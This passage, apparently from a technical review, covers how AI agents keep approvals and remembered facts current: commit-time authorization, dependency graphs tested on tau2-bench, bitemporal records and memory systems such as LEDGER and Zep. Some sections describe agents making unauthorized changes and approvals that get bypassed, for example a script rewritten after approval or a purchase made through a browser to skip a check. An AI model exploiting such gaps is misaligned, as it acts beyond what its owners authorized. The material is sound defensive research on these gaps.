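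In the other five, an approval survived a change that should have ended it:

- OpenClaw, an agent that can run commands on a user's machines, let someone obtain approval to run a script and then rewrite the script before it ran, according to GitLab's *OpenClaw's system.run approvals did not bind mutable script operands* (2026).
- OpenClaw also failed to check queued actions against the current policy on delivery, so an action could go ahead after the owner had tightened the rules, as GitLab's *OpenClaw may have stale policy enforcement for queued node actions* (2026) describes.
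- Cursor, a code editor, kept trusting an approved configuration entry after someone had replaced its command with a malicious one, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025).
- The remaining two, both in OpenClaw, involved a command name that came to point to a different program and a folder link that came to point elsewhere.

Only the queued action comes close to a withdrawn approval, so the advisories are better evidence that products misjudge what an approval covers than that they miss withdrawals. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so they also can't show how common such failures are.

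Popular software for building agents has the same gap, however. LangChain's approval feature pauses a tool call until a person accepts it, then runs the call without checking the approval or the record again. In 23 test runs, an owner changed something during the pause, and LangChain made all 28 pending changes without authority. The model did not run between the owner's change and the tool call, so even a careful model couldn't have prevented this.

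### When only part of an instruction changes

CommitGate can refuse an order, but it doesn't work out which permission the agent should ask for next. Asking the user to approve everything again would be safe but tedious, because many things won't have changed. *Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) records how permissions depend on one another, so the agent has to ask only for the missing ones.

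The record is a graph with three kinds of node: permissions from the user, facts from trusted sources, and consequences that follow from them, such as the amount to pay. Each node has a version number. A consequence also lists the versions of the nodes it depends on, and it stops being current when one of them changes. If Δ is the set of nodes that a new message or fact changes directly, the software has to update

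*I* = Δ ∪ Reach(Δ)

where Reach(Δ) contains everything that depends on those nodes, directly or through other nodes. It leaves the rest of the graph alone.

Suppose a user authorizes flights for passengers A and B, with a $100 limit on B's fare, and then moves B's trip to Saturday. The agent finds a Saturday flight for $120.

| Part of the graph | After the date change | After the 120-dollar quote |
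|---|---|---|
| A's date, flight and permissions | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| B's date | New version | Unchanged |
| B's flight | No longer valid | New flight proposed |
| B's price limit | Unchanged | Still 100 dollars |
| B's payment | No longer valid | Up to date, but not authorized |

The software now asks the user only whether to raise B's limit to 120 dollars. If the user agrees, it checks the booking again, confirms just before sending it that no versions have changed, and allows it once. If the booking broke an airline rule that the customer cannot waive, the software would block it outright.

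Some consequences need their own approval even when the user has approved the action. If a user pays for a $348 fare with a $500 certificate that gives no change, they lose the remaining $152. The software has to disclose that loss and get the user's consent. It doesn't ask the user for information it can derive, so if it knows neither the fare nor the resulting payment, it looks up the fare and calculates the payment.

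### Results on tau2-bench

Wang and colleagues tested the graph on 50 airline tasks and 114 shop tasks from tau2-bench, the successor to tau-bench. They counted a task as a safe success if the agent completed it without making any unauthorized or forbidden change. Two copies of GPT-5.6 Sol judged the changes, and a person settled their disagreements.

| Setting and model | Safe successes, without graph | Safe successes, with graph | Tasks with an unsafe change, without → with |
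|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.0% | 80.0% | 8 → 0 |
| Airline, GPT-5.6 Terra | 50.0% | 64.0% | 18 → 4 |
| Airline, Gemini 3.6 Flash | 50.0% | 72.0% | 23 → 2 |
| Shop, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.8% | 85.1% | 3 → 1 |
| Shop, GPT-5.6 Terra | 59.6% | 69.3% | 15 → 1 |
| Shop, Gemini 3.6 Flash | 78.1% | 82.5% | 8 → 0 |

The total number of tasks with an unsafe change fell from 75 to 8. Much of this drop may come from enforcing ordinary company rules rather than handling changed instructions. In one published example, the agent without the graph cancels a booking that was never eligible for cancellation.

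The evidence that selective updating itself makes agents safer is weaker. In the airline tasks, Wang and colleagues also tried a version that discarded all permissions after any relevant change. That version should reuse no more outdated permissions than the selective one. But with DeepSeek it left 8 tasks with an unsafe change, as many as with no graph. Each task ran only once, so chance may explain part of the difference.

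A second test shows more clearly that the graph reduces the number of questions the user has to answer. It contains 936 constructed cases in which permissions or facts change before a recorded action. When each method could get four answers per case, the graph safely reached the right outcome in 91.7% of cases, compared with 69.4% for asking for every missing item and 37.5% for discarding all permissions after a change. With 16 answers, the figures were 100%, 91.7% and 79.2%. Reusing the old approval without checking led to an unsafe action in 702 cases. The researchers designed the cases around the kinds of dependency the graph tracks, so these figures don't predict how many questions it would save in ordinary use.

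The graph doesn't replace a check at the commit point. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a fact can change between their last check and the airline's update, and that preventing this requires support from the airline's system.

### Omitted facts, other routes and extra refusals

Both methods depend on a developer listing every fact that matters. If the furniture maker's policy doesn't list the safety review of the sanding machine, CommitGate will approve the order without that review. *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (2026) describes a similar check that accepted all 700 legitimate actions in an outside test. It still let through invalid actions in 25% of the attacks, because its policy didn't include the rules those actions broke. According to Santos-Grueiro, the same paper reports 44.5% for its own reimplementation of commit-time authorization, though with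 a different policy and set-up.

The check also has to cover every way the agent could take the action. An agent with a company credit card and a web browser could buy the sanding machine from the supplier's website, bypassing a check in the ordering software.

A policy that ties an approval to too many facts causes unnecessary refusals. In the LangChain tests, an approval applied to a whole version of a ticket, so a change to a field unrelated to the request invalidated it. All five models also sent two changes to the same ticket at once. A person had approved both, but the first change created a new version, so the system refused the second. Tying an approval only to the facts it depends on avoids many such refusals. In another test, this allowed all nine legitimate actions that a broader version check had refused.

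A strict check refuses more actions when records change often. In a simulation in *When AI Agents Commit* (2026), a check that refused any action whose inputs had changed let 80.1% of transactions through when 20% of inputs changed. A more lenient version re-evaluated each action under the current facts and policy, and allowed some of the actions the strict check had refused without allowing any invalid change. For a purchase, the lenient version would accept a quotation whose delivery note has changed but whose price has not.

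Finally, the method relies on the services that issue the evidence. Santos-Grueiro proved in Lean, a proof-checking language, that commit-time authorization accepts an action only if a live approval covers it for the current version of the record. The proof assumes honest issuers, a unique identifier for each justification and a policy that requires a premise. An honest service can still be out of date. If the manager withdraws the approval by phone and nobody enters the withdrawal in the approval system, the system will still report the approval as live, and CommitGate will let the agent buy the machine.

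## Version records, expiry dates and the retirement of old documents

When people do enter a change in the company's records, software can identify the current entry and give the model only that one. The purchasing agent then never reads the old 5,000-euro limit, so it can't choose it by mistake.

### When a limit held and when the system learned it

A record needs both a valid time, the period in which a fact or rule held, and a recorded time, the period in which the system had it on file. The two differ whenever people report a change late or announce it early.

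Suppose the finance director decides on 20 April to lower the limit starting 1 May, but a clerk doesn't enter the change until 6 May. The software then closes the old row and adds two new ones. Each period includes its first day and excludes its last.

| Row | Limit | In force from | In force until | Recorded from | Recorded until |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5,000 euros | 8 January | No end date | 8 January | 6 May |
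| B | 5,000 euros | 8 January | 1 May | 6 May | No end date |
| C | 2,000 euros | 1 May | No end date | 6 May | No end date |

Every question about the limit now involves two dates, and the answer is in the row whose periods contain both.

| Question on 10 June | Date in force | Date of the record | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the limit today? | 10 June | 10 June | 2,000 euros (C) |
| What was the limit on 15 March? | 15 March | 10 June | 5,000 euros (B) |
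| What was the limit on 4 May? | 4 May | 10 June | 2,000 euros (C) |
| What limit did the record show on 4 May? | 4 May | 4 May | 5,000 euros (A) |

If the agent placed a 3,000-euro order on 4 May, an auditor can see from the last two answers that it broke the limit but followed the record. The auditor could not get both answers from a table with only one kind of date.

Databases have worked this way for decades, and several memory systems for agents now do too. The main table in *TOKI* (2026) has columns for all four dates and for the source of each fact. *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (2026) describes a store that never physically removes a version. An update or deletion only fills in the end dates.

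### Four ways to retire an old entry

| Method | Audit | Undoing a mistake | Risk that the model reads the old text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete it | The old value is gone | Only from a backup | None from this store, but copies may remain elsewhere |
| Overwrite it | The old value is gone, though the new one remains | Only from a backup | The same as for deletion |
| Mark it as superseded and link it to its successor | Full history | Reopen the old entry and close the new one | Low if every search filters by status |
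| Move it to an archive | Full history, if the archive keeps the dates | Move it back | Low until the agent searches the archive |

In *LEDGER*, Islam, Shuvo and colleagues (2026) measured how overwriting old facts affects answers about the past. They simulated coding sessions in which facts such as a service's database changed over time, then asked 93 questions about earlier dates. Mem0, which overwrites old values, answered 27 correctly. Their own system, LEDGER, which closes old entries but keeps them, answered 69. A model that read the whole history answered 74. Overwriting may not explain the whole gap between Mem0 and LEDGER, because they also extract and search for facts differently, but 27 of Mem0's wrong answers gave a later value for an earlier date.

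Keeping the old entry also makes a wrong replacement reversible, which *MoM* gives as a reason for retaining displaced values. *MEMOIR* (2026) guards against wrong replacements by asking a model, in three different wordings, whether the newer item replaces the older one, and requiring at least two of the three answers to agree. It then marks the old item as retired and links the new one to the source records of both.

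Marking information as outdated doesn't help if the search ignores the mark, as Graphiti's default search did in Murshed's test. An archive is safer because an ordinary search doesn't reach it. In *Compaction, decay and reinforcement in a two-tier conversational memory* (2026), facts that lose enough weight move from working memory to a searchable archive. According to the survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), many systems avoid deleting memories when storage is cheap, because heavy pruning can remove rarely used but essential facts.

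Deletion is the right method when someone asks the agent to forget something. LEDGER then erases past values as well as the current one, and keeps a tombstone, which records the deletion without the value. When a request only described the fact to forget, LEDGER never passed the deleted value to the answering model. Mem0 passed it on for 18 questions, though the researchers had connected Mem0 in a way that allowed deletion only by message number. LEDGER's deletion doesn't remove the value from older snapshots, cached answers or logs.

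### Recognising that one entry replaces another

Software has to recognise that a new entry contradicts an old one before it can retire the old one. The similarity scores used in search are a poor way to detect contradictions. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Yadav, 2026) compares labelled pairs of statements and reports that contradictions were on average slightly more similar to the original (0.812) than restatements were (0.800). For example, changing a port number from 8000 to 8080 alters a sentence less than rephrasing it does.

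Yadav's system, MemStrata, splits a simple statement into three parts, such as a service, the property "port" and the value 8080. When a new statement matches a stored one in the first two parts but has a different value, MemStrata marks the stored statement as no longer current and links it to the new one. On four sets of 20 to 30 changes to software projects, ordinary retrieval gave the old value in 15 to 40% of cases when required to answer, compared with 0 to 3% for MemStrata. Without the replacement rule, MemStrata's average accuracy fell from 99% to 33%.

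Yadav removed every date and label from the text, so ordinary retrieval could only guess which value was newer. Each statement was also a simple sentence with a single value. *Temporal Validity on Real Software Histories* (2026) tests the same system on real bug fixes from GitHub, but includes only fixes where the software had correctly matched the old and new statements. Neither test measures how often the matching fails on ordinary text.

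LEDGER also ranks sources by trust, with user messages, tool results and code changes highest, documents next and the agent's own messages last. A new value replaces the current one only if its source ranks at least as high. For example, if a user says that a service runs on PostgreSQL 14 and an old README later lists version 12, LEDGER stores the README's value as disputed and never shows it to the model. A migration log that shows version 16 does replace the user's value.

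LEDGER correctly answered 62 of 67 questions where a document or the agent itself had contradicted the user, compared with 31 for a model that read the whole history. Islam and colleagues based the test, the answer key and the system on the same ranking of sources, so the result shows that LEDGER applies the ranking reliably, but not that the ranking is right. They acknowledge that a newer and correct document can't override an older user statement. If the furniture maker published its 2,000-euro limit as a policy document, LEDGER would still return the 5,000 euros from the director's January message.

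The advantage grew with time. Over 540 simulated days, accuracy fell from 89.4% to 70.5% for the model that read everything, while LEDGER's stayed between 85.0% and 93.3%. But a record of current values leaves out most of what people say. On 210 questions from LongMemEval, the model scored 41.0% with LEDGER alone and 74.8% with the full history. Adding a search over the original messages raised LEDGER's score to 74.8% also, using about 1% of the text. But in the coding test, that version again gave the model outdated or otherwise wrong values for 193 of 512 questions. The model still answered 94.4% correctly, apparently because it relied on the ledger's entry, which came first.

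*Zep* (Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that stores facts as links in a graph, each with the four dates described above. A language model compares every new fact with related ones to detect contradictions. If two facts contradict each other over the same period, the software marks the older one as ending on the day the newer one begins.

The company's own results on LongMemEval are mixed. GPT-4o scored 71.2% overall with Zep and 60.2% with the full conversation. On questions about updated facts, Zep raised GPT-4o's score from 78.2% to 83.3% but lowered GPT-4o mini's from 76.9% to 74.4%. Zep gives the model each fact with its dates, and the smaller model may have had trouble using the dates.

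### Selecting the newest statement after the search

Software can also pick the current version between the search and the answer. FactConsolidation, the test with numbered facts, suits this because the fact with the highest number is always the current one. Letting software pick that fact has been credited with a gain of 10.8 points, but *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory* (Reddy and Challaram, 2026) traces most of that gain to a different step.

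GPT-4o mini was tested on the same ten search results in three ways. In the first, the model answered directly. In the other two, it first listed every statement that matched the question, and then either the model or a line of code picked the newest.

| Method | Average over four list lengths | Longest list |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 67.2% | 61% |
| List the matches, model picks | 76.0% | 82% |
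| List the matches, code picks | 78.0% | 82% |

Scores were 8.8 points higher with the list than with the direct method, and using code instead of the model to choose from the list added another 2.0. The list isn't the only cause of the 8.8-point difference, because the direct method also used a different prompt and more random sampling. When there were at least two matches to choose from, the code led to the right answer in 95.6% of cases and the model in 89.8%. A company can also test and log the code.

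The method did not help on LongMemEval's questions about updated facts, where it answered 26 of 45 correctly and the direct method answered 29. One question it got wrong was about a person's previous status, which code that always picks the newest entry can't answer.

### Searching within one version

Documentation often needs to stay available in many versions. In PyTorch, a machine-learning library, one component gained a setting called `bias` in version 2.1. When someone asks about that setting in version 2.0, an ordinary search ranks the 2.0 page last of seven, because the setting appears only on the later pages.

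*VersionRAG* (Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues, 2025) attaches a document name and version to every passage. A language model works out which document and version a question concerns, and the software searches only those passages. On 869 questions about software documentation, GPT-5.4 mini scored 40.5% with ordinary retrieval and 87.4% with version records. The records form a graph, but simply filtering by version label worked almost as well, scoring 85.5% compared with 86.1% for the graph on the same data. A company wiki may therefore need little more than a reliable version label on every passage.

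The full system scored 94.4% because it also stores the differences between consecutive versions. This helps with questions such as when a feature first appeared, because often no page states the answer and it has to be found by comparing versions. Storing the differences raised accuracy on such questions from 59% to 86%. When the researchers removed about three-quarters of the versions, the system named the exact version in only 19.6% of cases, but in 85.0% it correctly identified which two remaining versions the change fell between.

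The approach also worked on amended British laws, where accuracy rose from 24.5% to 74.8%. But the purchasing agent would rarely name a version when looking up its limit, so its software would also need to identify which version is in force.

### A score that counts outdated memories

For tests of memory, Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026), in *From Recall to Forgetting*, subtract a penalty for outdated facts, much as StateIF does for lapsed instructions:

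score = max(0, *P* − λ × (1 − *A*)), where λ = *F* / (*C* + *F*)

*C* is the number of current facts the answer should contain, and *P* is the share of them it contains. *F* is the number of outdated facts it should leave out, and *A* is the share of them it leaves out. Suppose *C* is 4 and *F* is 2. If the answer contains three of the current facts and one of the outdated ones, *P* is 0.75, *A* is 0.5 and λ is 1/3, so the score is 0.58.

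The penalty for including an outdated fact can be too mild. An answer with all nine current facts and one outdated fact scores 0.9, even if the outdated fact is the spending limit.

Their benchmark, Memora, simulates conversations over a week, a month or a quarter. Six memory systems, all using GPT-4o mini, lost an average of 18.2 points out of a possible 300 to the penalty after a week and 29.5 after a quarter. They also earned fewer points for current facts after a quarter, so the penalty grew from about 12% of those points to about 29%. The researchers inspected 25 failed recommendations from the system that did best on recommendations and traced 16 to outdated memories, such as suggesting a historical biography to a user who had moved on to contemporary fiction.

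### How long an entry can go without a check

For facts that change without notice, a record can hold an expiry date after which the agent must check them again. Suppose facts of some kind change at a constant average rate *r*. The chance that one of them still holds after time *t* is

P(still true) = *e*^(−*rt*)

If the company tolerates a 5% chance that the fact is stale when it expires, then 1 − *e*^(−*rt*) = 0.05, so *e*^(−*rt*) = 0.95 and

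*t* = −ln(0.95) / *r* ≈ 0.051 / *r*

If a timber merchant's delivery charge changes once a year on average, *r* is 1 per year and the period is 0.051 years, or about 19 days. As a rule of thumb, a 5% tolerance gives a period of about 5% of the average time between changes.

The right tolerance depends on what checks and mistakes cost. In the following example, a check costs 1 euro, the agent uses the charge for 50 orders a year, and each order based on an old charge costs the company 40 euros.

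| Expiry period | Checks per year | Stale at expiry | Stale on average | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 365 | 0.3% | 0.1% | 368 euros |
| 7 days | 52 | 1.9% | 1.0% | 71 euros |
| 19 days | 19 | 5% | 2.6% | 70 euros |
| 90 days | 4 | 22% | 11% | 232 euros |
| 365 days | 1 | 63% | 37% | 737 euros |

A daily check wastes money because it almost never finds a change, while a yearly check leaves the agent with the wrong charge more than a third of the time. The cost is about the same for any interval between one and three weeks, so a rough estimate of *r* is good enough here.

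Search engines face the same choice when they decide how often to revisit web pages. *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals* (2025) cites an estimate that up to 53% of major search engines' crawling traffic goes to pages that haven't changed. *Change Rate Estimation and Optimal Freshness in Web Page Crawling* (2020) also assumes, based on earlier experiments, that each page changes at a constant rate.

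That assumption is less safe for other facts, since Karhade found that most values become less likely to change the longer they have lasted. An expiry period could therefore grow each time a check finds no change. Karhade also sets a minimum expiry period equal to the usual interval between new observations. For example, if the merchant updates its price page only on Mondays, checking it on Thursday is pointless.

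Some systems let all facts decay at the same rate, or keep facts longer when the agent uses them. *Springdrift* (2026) halves its confidence in a fact every 30 days by default, although it leaves the stored record unchanged. At that rate, confidence in the spending limit would fall to about 0.01% of its original value after thirteen months, even if the director had never changed the limit. In *Compaction, decay and reinforcement in a two-tier conversational memory*, an ordinary fact leaves the working memory after 46 conversation turns if the agent never retrieves it, but after 206 if the agent has retrieved it ten times. This keeps useful facts available, but it would also preserve an outdated limit for longer if the agent looked it up for every order.

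### Conclusions drawn from a retired entry

Retiring the old limit doesn't correct what the agent concluded from it. Suppose the agent noted in March that, with five orders a week, it could commit at most 25,000 euros a week without approval. The director changed the limit for one order, so a rule that looks for two values of the same property would leave the note unchanged.

Truth maintenance systems, programs developed in the 1970s, stored the justifications for each belief and kept the belief in use only as long as at least one justification held.

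| Belief | Justification | After the limit falls to 2,000 euros |
|---|---|---|
| The limit is 5,000 euros per order | The director's January message | Withdrawn |
| Five orders can commit 25,000 euros | The 5,000-euro limit and five orders a week | Withdrawn; the new figure is 10,000 |
| The account needs 25,000 euros each Monday | The weekly maximum | Withdrawn |
| Plywood should come from the nearest mill | Its usual order is under 5,000 euros; separately, it is the cheapest | Stays, because it is still the cheapest |

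The software keeps withdrawn beliefs and their justifications, so it can restore them if the premise returns. A justification can also depend on the absence of information. For example, the agent may believe that the mill delivers overnight as long as it has no report to the contrary.

These older programs reasoned with explicit rules and could record each justification as they went. A language model's notes often don't include what they depend on, so an agent has to list the inputs when it saves a note or infer the dependencies later. CUPMem infers them when an update arrives. *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (2026) combines known relations between a patient's records with a search for similar records.

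*Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) describes a method in which the model, before answering, lists the messages that set or changed each relevant value. It then recalculates any figure that depends on those values instead of quoting an old one. For the weekly maximum, it would find the current limit and multiply by five. Because the method doesn't store links, the model has to find every input again for each question. The method also retires a fact only when something explicitly replaces it or it expires, so it would miss implicit updates.

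### Checking documents against the code

Software can check some documents against the code they describe. A simple check collects every path, command and function name in an instruction file, looks for each one in the project, and reports any that are missing. The README checker that Treude and Baltes tried also raised false alarms, so such a check should probably warn the team rather than block changes.

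Running a documented command reveals more than searching for its name. Python's doctest tool runs the examples in a document and compares the results with those printed there. In pyflow, running the stale test command by itself would have exposed the missing folder. Version numbers are also easy to compare. A check could have compared Supabase's instruction to avoid React 19 patterns with the React version listed in the project's files.

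The best time for such a check is when someone moves or renames a file, because that person knows the new location and can correct the line instead of deleting it. A program can also count how many files follow a rule such as "Use print() for progress messages". If almost none do, it should prompt the team to confirm whether the rule is outdated or marks the start of a migration.

### Undated text, partial changes, drafts and wrong links

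Many documents have no date, and software that needs a date may supply the wrong one. LEDGER dates every change to the message that reports it, so "we migrated last Tuesday" is recorded as a change made today. Zep can work out which Tuesday was meant, but it treats a statement in the present tense as true from the date attached to its source. If someone imports an undated wiki page and the software attaches the import date, the page's 5,000-euro limit appears to take effect today and replaces the limit actually in force. It would be safer to leave the date empty and not let undated text replace anything.

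New documents often replace only part of an old one. A purchasing policy that sets a new limit but doesn't mention solvents leaves the old solvent rule in force. If the software retires the whole old policy, the agent loses the solvent rule, and if it retires nothing, both limits remain. Reddy and Challaram recommend keeping version information at the level where conflicts occur, here for each rule. Even then, MemStrata's and LEDGER's replacement rules assume that a property has only one value, so if the company approves a second timber supplier, either system could retire the first.

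The newest version may also be a draft. If the director circulates a proposal in June for a 3,000-euro limit, software that selects the latest date will adopt that limit. In *DuplexLedger* (2026), a paper on speech agents, a later mention of an item can't replace the active value unless the system also classifies it as an update. Company documents need a similar field that records approval and who gave it. Dates can mislead even among approved versions. Stuhlmann and colleagues point out that Python 3.8.10 and 3.9.5 came out on the same day, and that the documentation for 3.6.15 is newer than that for 3.8.10. They did not test VersionRAG on histories with such parallel branches.

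Finally, the software can link the wrong entries. LEDGER may store "inventory" and "inventory-service" as different things, so a change to one leaves the other's old value in force. Of its 47 failures in the main coding test, 20 occurred because it didn't connect the question to a stored fact, and four because it had missed an indirectly worded update. The software could also make the opposite error, confusing the limit for orders with the limit for travel and retiring a rule that still applies. A link from the retired rule to its successor makes that error easy to reverse, but the agent won't see the retired rule, so someone else has to notice that it is missing.
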